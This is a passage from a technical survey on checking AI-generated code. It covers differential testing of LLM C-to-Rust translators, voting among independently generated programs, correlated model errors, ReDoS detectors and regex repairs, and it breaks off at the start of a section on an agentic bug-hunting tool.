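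An earlier experiment found a similar tendency to approve. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether 62 people could tell if a team of robots following formal rules would always win capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time. They did much better on valid rules than on invalid ones, and putting the rules into English made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored higher but tended to be overconfident.

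Participants who used PICK did better when judging example strings than when choosing among regexes. Reviewers of properties might benefit from similar help. A tool like PROBE, from Li and colleagues, could show them a wrong program that satisfies the property, so they could see what the property leaves out.

Automated review of specifications can also miss errors. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that property-based testing caught two of seven specification errors that a language-model judge had missed. The testing missed some errors because the generated test cases happened to satisfy the faulty constraints.

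Even if a reviewer correctly approves a property, the test may not check it adequately. One of Haeri and Ghelichi's rules said that a function for splitting a list into chunks must report an error if the chunk size is less than 1. The model tested this with a size of 0, which correctly caused an error, and missed that the function accepted −1. A generator that drew from all integers below 1 would almost certainly have caught the bug, but the reviewer would have to look at the test to know which sizes it used.

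## Comparing generated code with another program

Anyone who reviews a property has to judge whether it rules out enough wrong answers. Differential testing avoids that judgement by comparing the new code with a trusted program that already does the same job, because the trusted program gives a complete answer for every input. The earlier check of the date regex against Python's date library was an example. The method suits translation from one programming language to another especially well, because the old program serves as the specification.

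### Setting up a comparison

A tester has to choose a reference program, the inputs to try, the outputs to compare and the differences to ignore. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) gives an example where all of these choices matter. A small C function packs four bytes into one 32-bit number by shifting the second byte 8 places to the left, the third 16 and the fourth 24. FLOURINE, a system that uses a language model to translate C into Rust, produced a version that shifts each byte while it is still only eight bits wide. The kind of shift it uses treats 8, 16 and 24 places as no shift, so the function adds the bytes together. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C returns 775,475,992 and the Rust returns 337.

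The original C is the reference here, since a translation should behave like the original. However, any bug in the C then counts as correct behaviour.

The choice of inputs matters, because both versions return 7 for the bytes 7, 0, 0 and 0. Random bytes would expose the fault almost every time, but many programs need more structured inputs. A binary search, for example, works only on a sorted list, and a good test looks for some values that are in the list and some that aren't. DiFuzzi, a tool that Dristi and Dwyer (2026) present in *DIFUZZI*, has a language model write a suitable generator. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte strings and sends it back for repair if it crashes or if the reference program fails on its inputs. Only 8 of the 459,000 inputs from the finished generators made a reference program fail. This filter can miss differences between parsers, because it treats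 malformed text as invalid if the reference parser raises an error on it, and two parsers may well handle such text differently.

The packing function's only output is the number it returns, but a command-line tool also produces error messages, files and a numeric exit code that signals success or failure. A library may call functions in the program that uses it. RustAssure, another translator, turned a C parser for comma-separated tables into Rust code that differs from the original in such a call. When a certain option is on, the C code reports a missing field differently from an empty pair of quotation marks, so the calling program can distinguish `a,,b` from `a,"",b`. The Rust code reports both the same way, but a test that compared only the text of the fields would still pass.

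Some differences are legitimate because C leaves the results of certain operations undefined, which allows a compiler to do anything with them. In the packing function, if the fourth byte is 128 or more, shifting it 24 places overflows a signed 32-bit integer, which is undefined. This happens for half of all random inputs, and no translation can be wrong on them.

Hassnain therefore counted a difference only if the C code passed under sanitizers, tools that report undefined operations and bad memory accesses while a program runs. The code also had to give the same results at three compiler optimisation levels and with both ways that C compilers may represent characters.

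### Eleven translators and their checks

Rust prevents many of the memory errors that cause security holes in C, and the US government has urged programmers to adopt languages like it. Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Each system checks its translations automatically, and its developers report the share that pass as the success rate.

Most of these systems send failures back to the model until the Rust code passes, so a fair test needs held-out inputs, which the repair loop has not used. Developers reported held-out results for only six of the 25 systems whose repair loop runs inputs. Only one of the 34 checks had itself been tested, on translations that its developers knew were wrong.

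For eleven systems, the developers had released runnable versions of both the original C and the translated Rust. Hassnain tested nearly 1,000 of these translations and found 160 defects in 126 of them, with every system affected. Each faulty mechanism counts as one defect, however many inputs it affects. Ninety-three defects caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 did so only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C, so some of those translations may be better than the originals.

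The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of those, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect.

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by the system's check | Planted bugs that the re-test caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | at least 78% (whole numbers), 60% (arrays and decimals) |
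| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% (number functions) |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | not reported |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | no verdict | not reported |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | no verdict | not reported |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | no verdict | 91% |

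The defect rates don't support a ranking, because some of these translations are one-line functions and others are entire programs. The count also involved judgement. Hassnain started with 180 candidates and dropped 20, three of them under rules added after seeing the cases. An AI assistant grouped the differences and proposed which to exclude. Hassnain labelled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's labels, and they disagreed on whether to count two of them.

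### A proof that compared nothing

One of VERT's functions should compute the $n$th hexagonal number, $n(2n-1)$. The Rust version adds up the first $n$ odd numbers, which gives $n^2$:

| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 276 |
| Rust | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 144 |

VERT's records list this translation as passing both a fuzzer and Kani, a model checker, which tries either to prove that an assertion holds for every allowed input or to find an input that breaks it. The assertion here was that the Rust and a copy of the C return the same value. But the test script ran the Rust on the fixed value 12 before it chose an input of 0 or 1 for the copy of the C. Hassnain found that Kani could never reach the assertion. No input could therefore break it, and Kani reported success.

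This is a vacuous pass. VERT's records contain 90 passes from this form of model checking, and none of them reached the assertion. Giving both programs the same input would still not have exposed the hexagonal-number error if that input were 0 or 1, the only values at which the two formulas agree ($n^2 - n = 0$).

Passing the fuzzer may have shown just as little, because the command that VERT's developers released only replays saved inputs, and only 2 of the 506 benchmark programs come with any. The records don't show whether the developers ran it differently. Hassnain spent 30 seconds fuzzing each of the 36 defective functions that take whole numbers. The fuzzer reported failures in 24, but only six of those had real differences on inputs for which the C code's behavior is well defined.

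A simple way to detect a vacuous pass is to replace the assertion with one that is always false. If the check still passes, it never reached the assertion.

### Comparing only part of the output

RustMap's version of the compression program bzip2 starts every file it writes with 5,000 zero bytes, so the ordinary decompressor rejects the files. RustMap's check could not detect this defect because it first ran the output through bzip2recover, a tool that salvages damaged archives, which removed the defect before the check decompressed and compared the result.

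The translation has three more faults, which the check's test files evidently didn't trigger. It crashes on one-byte files, encodes runs of identical bytes incorrectly, and changes every byte value from 128 to 255. Plain English text has no bytes that high, but UTF-8, the most common text encoding, uses two of them for the letter "é".

SACTOR's translation of a poker program contains a function that returns true for every card. SACTOR's test printed a failure message but ended with the exit code for success, and the check read only the exit code.

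C2SaferRust translated `tail`, which prints the end of a file. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes, but the Rust version prints the last three lines because it stores the user's choice of bytes or lines in a new local variable, while the rest of the program still reads the old global one. C2SaferRust logged this rewrite as passing, but the translation failed one of the system's own tests when Hassnain ran them again. The translated `head`, which prints the start of a file, loses 4,095 bytes of the file in its own acceptance test. The test can't detect this because it sends the output to `/dev/full`, a device on which every write fails.

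When a check compared everything, it worked on the inputs it ran. Hassnain replayed 1,129 of the inputs that ACTOR had recorded, and they exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. FLOURINE's fuzzer had rejected all six of its faulty files, including the byte-packing function. FLOURINE's developers had included 20 rejected first attempts in the 286 successes they published.

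Missing inputs were the more common problem. For 109 defects in accepted translations, Hassnain could determine whether the check had run an input that would expose the defect, and for 105 of them it had not. For example, His2Trans translated a function that appends a given number of characters to a text, but the Rust version ignores the number and appends all the characters. None of the 14 tests His2Trans wrote for the library called this function. The original project's test for it fails on the Rust version.

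### Grading the comparison itself

Hassnain's harnesses, the scripts that run both programs and compare them, can also miss defects. Hassnain planted bugs in translations that agreed with the C code, for instance by swapping one arithmetic operator for another or changing a constant by one. The harnesses caught between 20% and 91% of the planted bugs.

The 20% figure is for C2SaferRust, with 1,892 planted bugs. Hassnain could not show that 935 of the uncaught bugs were harmless, including 619 in code that the harness never ran. The count of nine defects in that system's utilities is therefore probably too low, and the clean result for the fourth utility is weak evidence that it has no defects.

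Planted bugs can also make a harness look better than it is. Dristi and Dwyer tried DiFuzzi on 500 pairs of programs. It detected every pair that behaved differently when the second program was a copy of the first with one small planted edit, but 92% of such pairs when a person or a language model had written the second program separately. DiFuzzi runs up to 1,000 inputs per pair by default. Even if 1,000 independently drawn inputs showed no difference, the programs could still differ on about 0.3% of inputs.

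Three language models judged the same pairs of programs by reading the code, which was less reliable than running it. They recognised nearly all of the planted edits, but only 51% to 82% of the differences between separately written programs.

### Known solutions and developers' fixes

New code can sometimes be compared with another program that solves the same problem, even though it has no original to match. For *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, Allamanis and Yin (2025) collected about 10,000 generated Python programs to compare with a benchmark's reference solutions. They also built a tool, ProbeGen, in which a language model is given two programs and proposes inputs for which their outputs might differ. The model then receives the outputs and tries again.

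Many of the differences it found didn't matter. One task asked for a list of positions without specifying their order, so `[3, 4]` and `[4, 3]` were both right. In another, the programs disagreed about what to do with a negative number of students. A third task was to count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. For the Greek letters "ΣΣ", one program converted the whole text to lower case and got "σς", because Greek has a special form of sigma for the end of a word. The other converted each letter separately and got "σσ". That difference might not matter in a student exercise but could be a bug in software for Greek users.

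A second model call filtered out differences that seemed irrelevant. After filtering, ProbeGen reported a significant difference from the reference in 24.3% of the programs that had passed the benchmark's unit tests. Allamanis and Yin checked a sample by hand and judged 77.1% of the reported differences valid, so their estimate is

$$24.3\% \times 0.771 \approx 18.7\%.$$

To get varied mistakes, the researchers told the models to write as various kinds of programmer, including "careless", "tired" and "incompetent" ones, so the result isn't an error rate for ordinary generated code. It does show how much the unit tests miss. ProbeGen also misses some errors, since 5.9% of the programs that both methods could run failed the unit tests although ProbeGen found no difference.

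A generated patch for a bug can be compared in the same way with the fix that the developers adopted, but it is harder to tell which differences are errors. A bug report often describes a single failure, while the developers' fix also determines how the program behaves in cases that the report never mentions. If the patch behaves differently in those cases, it may be wrong or equally good, and someone who knows what the program is for has to decide which.

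### Selecting code by disagreement

With no trusted program at all, a developer can generate several versions and compare them with one another. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, describe a tool called DiffCodeGen that does this in four steps:

1. A language model writes 18 candidate programs for the same request.
2. A fuzzer runs one of the candidates for a minute and saves inputs that reach new parts of its code.
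3. DiffCodeGen runs every candidate on those inputs and measures the distance between each pair, which is the fraction of inputs on which their outputs differ.
4. It divides the candidates into two groups by distance and returns the most central member of the larger group.

On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, this raised the share of solved problems by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points. GPT-4o mini went from 40.9% to 54.4%, and the stronger GPT-5 nano from 88.5% to about 91%. The selection step is cheap because it calls a language model only for a little help with running library functions.

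A large majority was still a poor sign that a program was correct. With GPT-4.1 nano, the larger group contained 87% of the candidates on average, but the programs chosen from it solved only 54% of the problems. The tool always divides the candidates into two groups, so programs in the same group may differ somewhat. He, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can choose a wrong program with high confidence if most candidates reflect the same misconception or the request is ambiguous.

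Choosing the program whose text most resembles the other candidates has a similar weakness. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) found that this amplified common mistakes when they used ten fairly small models, an effect they call the "popularity trap". Checking a program against a generated specification can have the same problem. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives a case in which a separately generated condition on the output repeated the program's error, so the wrong answer passed the check.

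### Programs that fail together

Long before language models, engineers proposed having separate teams write the same safety-critical program and choosing each output by a vote among the versions. The case for this depended on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

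Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the 241 results each program produced per input with those of a trusted 28th program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million test inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so by chance the two would be expected to share about 0.3 failures.

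Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which engineers had already debugged in an earlier experiment. They cautioned that their result came from a single problem, and that voting might still help, though less than the theory predicted. Supporters of voting criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

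In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

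Most of the shared failures came from one geometric check. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but all three fit inside a circle of radius 5. The same mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs.

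Ron and colleagues tested voting by forming all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and taking each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. But at the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419.

One shared fault can account for nearly all of this. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote goes wrong on those inputs if at least two of the three members have the fault, which is true of

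$$\binom{18}{2} \times 30 + \binom{18}{3} = 4{,}590 + 816 = 5{,}406$$

groups. The actual number of groups that ever failed was 5,452. If every program had instead failed independently at the average rate, a group would have failed about $3 \times 387^2 / 10^6 \approx 0.45$ times in a million inputs, not 131.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose each version of a program has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer to some question. If the errors are independent, the chance that $n$ versions are all wrong is $0.1^n$. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a misconception that every version shares. If $c$ is the chance of the shared error and $r$ the chance that a version goes wrong on its own when there is no shared error, then all $n$ are wrong with probability

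$$c + (1-c)\,r^n.$$

Here $c = 0.05$, and $r$ must be about 0.053 to keep the total at 10%.

| Versions | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, half of errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

A second version removes most of the risk that voting can remove, and further versions add almost nothing. The shared misconception reduces the value of a unanimous answer even more. Under the pessimistic assumption that versions that are wrong together always give the same wrong answer, five agreeing versions would be wrong about one time in 59,000 if their errors were independent, but about one time in 16 with the shared misconception.

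Measurements on generated code also show that programs share many of their errors. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 competition problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, much as a developer would. Among the rest, a single program had a reliability score of 88%, averaged across problems. Letting five programs vote raised the score to 91%. If their errors had been independent, voting would have raised it to about 95%, so the actual gain was only 44% of what independence would have allowed.

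The choice of models mattered most, and changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. No combination did better than the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97%, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a developer would most want another program to compare against. Even programs that failed on different inputs were often wrong for the same reason. On one problem about connected values in a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs relied on totals such as the grid's size instead of checking how the values were arranged.

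It is unclear whether better models' mistakes will be more independent. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, though they didn't test the largest frontier systems. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on general question-answering benchmarks, more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Overlapping failures and agreement on a wrong answer are different measures, since two programs can fail the same test with different outputs.

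*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how often models can make the same errors outside programming. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes could not identify which one.

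## Regex-safety tools measured on large collections

A backtracking regex engine can be extremely slow on patterns that let it divide the same text in many ways. Researchers have built many detectors to find such patterns before an attacker does, but these tools seldom agree with each other. Tests on thousands of real regexes show how far a developer can rely on a warning, or on the lack of one.

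### How the detectors work

The simplest static tools search the text of a regex for suspicious constructions, such as one repeat inside another. Bhuiyan and colleagues explain that this is fast but takes little account of what the regex matches. A rule against nested repeats also flags `(a+b)+`, which is harmless because each repetition of the group must end in "b", so any text can be divided into repetitions in only one way. Other static tools analyse an automaton built from the regex. They are more accurate, but they can be slow on complicated patterns, and their simplified model of the engine can cause both false alarms and missed problems.

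Dynamic tools run the regex and measure how much work the matching takes. ReScue, for instance, searches for slow inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most time-consuming strings it has found so far. Any slow match it finds is real, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the regex is safe. In one comparison that Bhuiyan and colleagues cite, ReScue took about 2,000 times as long as a static tool.

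Hybrid tools use static analysis to propose a weak point and an attack string, then run the regex on that string to check whether it is slow. This removes many false alarms, but they still miss weaknesses that their static analysis doesn't detect. A few detectors use machine learning instead. *Exploring Motif-based Heterogeneous Graph Learning for ReDoS Detection* presents one, ReDoS-MotifGNN, which converts each regex into a graph and uses it to predict whether the regex is vulnerable.

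Researchers also disagree about what counts as slow. Bhuiyan and colleagues found studies with thresholds of 100,000, 100 million and 10 billion steps. At 100 million steps a second, those thresholds range from a millisecond to 100 seconds. The permitted length of the attack string matters just as much. Three of the studies used strings of 128 characters, on which `a*a*b` takes at most 8,385 steps, below all three thresholds. On 20,000 characters it takes about 200 million steps, above the two lower thresholds. Two tools can therefore classify this regex differently without either having a bug.

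### Five tools on the same regexes

Mahassadi and colleagues compared five detectors on more than 3,000 regexes. Saferegex and RAT are static tools, ReScue is dynamic, and ReDoSHunter and Revealer are hybrids. Of the regexes, 2,853 came from RegexLib, a public library that developers copy patterns from. The rest came from programs with known ReDoS vulnerabilities, both before and after developers fixed them.

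Between them, the five tools flagged 1,411 regexes, of which 1,051 (74%) were flagged by only one tool. Only five regexes were flagged by all five tools, and these were rather simple patterns with overlapping repeats.

When only one tool flags a regex, either that tool has raised a false alarm or the other four have missed a vulnerability. The comparison can't show which, because nobody knows which of the regexes are vulnerable. Mahassadi and colleagues suspect that many of Saferegex's warnings are false alarms. They are more inclined to believe ReDoSHunter when it alone flags a regex, because it covers constructions that the others don't.

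On RegexLib, Saferegex flagged 608 regexes and RAT, whose developers designed it to avoid false alarms, flagged only 74. But RAT's 74 included some that no other tool flagged, so the tools can't simply be ranked from strict to lenient. ReScue found strings that made 211 of the RegexLib regexes run slowly. It timed out on another 680, which suggests a problem but doesn't demonstrate one.

The paper's totals should be treated as approximate, because they don't all agree. It gives the number of regexes from the unfixed programs as both 379 and 323. It also says that at least one tool flagged 15% of RegexLib, but Saferegex alone flagged 21%. The 15% matches the researchers' stricter rule, which counts a regex as vulnerable only if certain combinations of tools flag it. They report that 25.5% of all the regexes met this rule, but their counts give about 15%. These discrepancies don't change the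 main finding, because the tools would still disagree widely if the 74% were off by several points.

### A known vulnerability that two tools missed

CVE-2018-20164, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concerns a regex that checks web request headers for words such as "spider" and "crawl", which identify automated visitors. The regex begins with an optional run of characters that can match either `[A-z0-9]+` or `[A-z-]+`, and one of these words must follow soon after.

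Both kinds of run can consist of ordinary letters. Suppose a header contains thousands of letters but none of the words. A backtracking engine tries every length for the first kind of run and then every length for the second. If it is searching for a match anywhere in the header, it starts again from each letter. For $n$ letters, that makes at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2i = n(n+1)$$

attempts, or about 64 million for a header of 8,000 letters.

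ReDoSHunter, Revealer and ReScue flagged this regex, but RAT and Saferegex did not. Mahassadi and colleagues call the two misses puzzling because the regex fits the definition of a vulnerable regex in each tool's paper.

The regex may also have a fault that none of the five tools checks for. Its range `[A-z]` includes the six punctuation marks that fall between the capital and small letters in the character table, and the author may have meant `[A-Za-z]`. The extra characters have little effect on the regex's speed, but they change which strings match.

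Another known vulnerability involves a regex with a backreference. RAT, which doesn't support backreferences, missed the vulnerability, as did Revealer, which supports them. The researchers also describe a regex for identifying iPads that they consider obviously vulnerable. ReScue timed out on it, Saferegex gave no verdict, and the other three tools classified it as safe.

### From a flagged regex to a stalled program

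A regex that a tool correctly flags as unsafe may still pose no risk in the program that contains it. An attacker can exploit the regex only if they can send text to it and the program doesn't first change or reject that text in a way that prevents the attack.

In *PUFFERDOS*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 95 regexes that detectors had flagged in 12 Python projects, including NumPy and LangChain. Their tool confirmed 59 by producing an input that caused a slow match when passed through the program itself. By the time the researchers submitted the paper, developers had confirmed 21.

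The researchers examined the other 36 by hand. They concluded that 30 were false alarms:

- 21 were in internal code that no user input reaches, including five in NumPy that only read the version of the computer's processor;
- nine were behind some protection, such as a regex engine that doesn't backtrack.

In the remaining six cases, the tool could not trace how the program handled the input, so some of those may be exploitable. Between 62% and 68% of the flagged regexes were therefore exploitable. The share could be quite different in other kinds of software.

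It is also unclear how often anyone exploits these weaknesses. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public account of a denial-of-service attack that used ReDoS, and they describe maintainers who dispute reports of ReDoS vulnerabilities or dismiss them as noise. But of 286 ReDoS vulnerabilities that Mahassadi and colleagues looked up, 277 were on a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, drawn partly from security companies' data. None of the ReDoS vulnerabilities they studied is in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The two papers' findings are hard to reconcile, unless perhaps the companies' data include attempts that did little harm.

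### Repairs that change what the regex accepts

Some tools rewrite vulnerable regexes automatically. Mahassadi and colleagues ran one of them, RegexScalpel, on the 537 regexes that met their stricter rule, then ran the detectors again on the repaired versions. RegexScalpel proposed repairs for 401 regexes, and 364 of those no longer met the rule, which is 68% of the original 537. The paper reports a success rate of 90.7% because it leaves out the 136 regexes for which the tool proposed nothing. RegexScalpel did much worse on regexes from the programs with known vulnerabilities, where 30 of its 62 repairs still met the rule.

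RegexScalpel often limits a repeat to 500 rounds or adds the anchors `^` and `$`. Either change can make the regex reject text that it used to accept. With anchors, for example, a regex that used to find an order number inside a sentence would match only if the number were the entire text.

Language models can help with repairs, but they can introduce the same kind of error. Sung, Hahn and Han (2026), in *Repairing Regex Vulnerabilities via Localization-Guided Instructions*, used RegexScalpel's rules to locate the dangerous part of each regex and then asked a model to rewrite it. They tested this on 1,000 vulnerable regexes:

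| Method | Repaired | Strings accepted by the original that the new regex also accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RegexScalpel | 43.6% | 79% |
| Model with location, GPT-5 | 49.2% | 90% |
| Model with location, Phi-4 | 59.0% | 86% |
| Phi-4 alone | 32.9% | not reported |

The researchers chose 500 regexes that RegexScalpel could make safe by their test and 500 that it couldn't, so its 43.6% is not a typical success rate. They counted a regex as repaired if ReDoSHunter found no vulnerability within a minute and the new regex shared at least some sample strings with the original. This is a weak test of safety, given how often the detectors disagree, and an even weaker test of correctness, because a repair could reject most of the strings the original accepted and still count.

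Sung and colleagues present three repairs as examples of a model using context well, but each new regex rejects ordinary text:

- The regex for a block of code in the PHP language went from `<\?(=|php)(.+?)\?>` to `<\?(=|php)([^\?>]+?)\?>`. The new one can't match a block that contains `>`, although PHP programs constantly use `->` to refer to part of an object.
- The regex for a web link no longer allows `<` in the link's text, so it rejects any link with a word in bold.
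- The regex for the line that introduces each change in Git, a tool that records changes to code, now allows line numbers of at most three digits and requires any line count to have exactly two.

In the third case, the original regex accepts `@@ -12,7 +12,7 @@` and the repaired version rejects it. Git normally shows three unchanged lines on either side of a change, so editing one line in the middle of a file produces a count of 7. The repaired regex would reject one of the most common lines of this kind. The researchers say the model recognised the format and restricted the numbers to a plausible range.

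An exact comparison of the old and new regexes would have exposed all three differences, because none of the regexes uses backreferences. Sung and colleagues compared each pair on sample strings because exact comparison doesn't work for every regex. A developer repairing a single short regex could run the exact comparison and then look at the strings on which the versions differ.

### Removing the hazard instead

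A detector is less important if the engine can't become slow in the first place. Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed the engines of nine programming languages and found that most now have some defence:

| Language | Defence | On by default? | What it gives up or leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go, Rust | Linear-time engine | Yes | No backreferences or lookaround |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | Optional linear-time engine, 2020 | No | Regexes with those features still backtrack |
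| C# (.NET) | Time limit, 2012; linear-time engine, 2022 | No | The linear-time engine lacks those features |
| Ruby | Memoization and an optional time limit, 2022 | Memoization only | No memoization for regexes with those features |
| Java | Limited caching, 2016 | Yes | Some regexes remain slow |
| PHP, Perl | Limits on the amount of work | Yes | Some legitimate matches may fail |
| Python | None | – | Fully exposed |

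Memoization records failed attempts so that the regex engine doesn't repeat them. Ruby's developers added it in version 3.2 with about 1,100 lines of code, roughly 5% the size of the existing engine. The change protects existing programs without anyone having to find or rewrite their regexes.

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 regexes that detectors had predicted would be slow, half of them exponential and half polynomial. They ran attack strings on each engine before and after its defences were added, with any optional defences turned on. The number of slow regexes fell substantially. Exponential cases disappeared in C# and JavaScript but persisted in Ruby and Java, and polynomial cases persisted in JavaScript and Java. These measurements contradict the claim by Mahassadi and colleagues that Ruby 3.2's new algorithm makes ReDoS attacks impossible.

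Time limits work with every regex feature, but a limit short enough to protect a busy server may also interrupt a legitimate match on a long document. The program then has to handle a result that is neither a match nor a failure to match.

Length limits are simpler, but whether they work depends on how the regex slows down. The email checker discussed earlier has a limit of 254 characters, and at that length `a*a*b` takes at most about 33,000 steps. But `(a+)+$` can stall an engine for seconds with only 30 letters. Choosing a limit based on known attack strings is also risky. Xu and colleagues describe a widely used library that cuts its input to 1,000 characters before matching. That limit appeared safe because one tool's attack string needed 500,000 characters to cause a ten-second hang, but the researchers' own tool still exploited the regex.

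Switching engines may change how a regex behaves, even if the regex itself stays the same. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a study of eight languages that found differences in behaviour or speed for a quarter of regexes. A developer who moves a regex from Python to Go to make it safe should therefore retest which strings it accepts.

### Speed and correctness of generated regexes

Early studies of language models found few slow regexes but many wrong ones. *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval* (Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on 762 regex descriptions from RegexLib, with about 25 test strings per task. GPT-3.5 produced a regex that passed every test on its first attempt about 33% of the time. ReDoSHunter flagged 3.5% of GPT-3.5's regexes as vulnerable, while ReScue flagged 0.3% of the same regexes. *Understanding Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* (Siddiq, Zhang and Santos, 2024)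 found that the models' vulnerable regexes mostly slow down polynomially, as vulnerable regexes in real software do.

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) collected 1,203 regexes from code that ChatGPT wrote for actual users in 2023 and 2024. They counted 354 of them (29.4%) as vulnerable. The figures for individual languages add up to 349 of 1,193, which is almost the same share. In the English conversations, the model never warned that a regex might have this vulnerability.

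That 29.4% may not mean that ChatGPT wrote slower regexes than people did, because four of the tools that Mahassadi and colleagues ran on RegexLib give conflicting answers:

| Result | RegexLib | ChatGPT conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by Saferegex | 21% | 47% |
| Flagged by ReDoSHunter | at most 18% | 22% |
| Slow string found by ReScue | 7% | 2% |
| Flagged by Revealer | 7% | 1% |

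ChatGPT's regexes were more than twice as likely to be flagged as vulnerable by Saferegex, but only about a fifth as likely to be flagged by Revealer. Even a single tool's rates vary widely by task. ReDoSHunter flagged 3.5% of GPT-3.5's regexes in the earlier experiment and 22% of those from the conversations.

None of these studies measured models released in 2026. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave some of the users' prompts to five newer models but didn't repeat the regex scan on the results.

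Models have become considerably more accurate at writing regexes since GPT-3.5. Çakar and colleagues asked models to write regexes from lists of strings to accept and reject, taken from real software and from RegexLib. Regexes from OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, handled 97% of the strings correctly when the whole string had to match, and 75% when the regex had to find the right part of a longer text. Searching a database of existing regexes did equally well on the first task, at 98%, but worse on the second, at 65%.

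These scores measure performance on example strings that the models saw in the request, and if a regex got some wrong, the model had up to three chances to correct it. The researchers also generated new strings to compare each regex with the one the developer had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two always agreed, o3-mini averaged 0.65 on whole-string tasks and 0.38 on the others. A regex can evidently satisfy all the examples and still differ from the developer's on many other strings.

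However, the developer's regex isn't always the better one. One task was to recognise loopback addresses, which a computer uses to connect to itself. They consist of 127 followed by three numbers from 0 to 255, separated by dots. The developer's regex allowed any three numbers of up to three digits, so it accepted 127.999.999.999. The regex from o3-mini correctly limited the numbers to 255. RFixer, an older tool that builds regexes from examples without a language model, produced `(([12\.570]){3}){3,5}`, which accepts 127.0.0.1 but also a row of nine zeros. None of the three regexes contains an unbounded repeat, so a safety analysis should pass them all, including the two that accept strings that aren't addresses.

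## Bug hunts and projects that relied on checks

Researchers who plant bugs or grade generated regexes decide what counts as an error, but when they test software that other people maintain, the maintainers decide, and every mistaken report wastes their time. Bug hunts in widely used software therefore give a better idea of how many alarms are real and how much work it takes to find out. At least one large project accepted a generated parser mainly because it passed its checks, and later bug fixes give some idea of what those checks missed.

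### Nearly a thousand reports from one agent

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that looks for bugs in Python code without supervision. It reads a module, chooses properties that the documentation, comments or calling code support, and tests them with the Hypothesis library. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the test itself is wrong. If so, it revises the test; otherwise, it writes a bug report.

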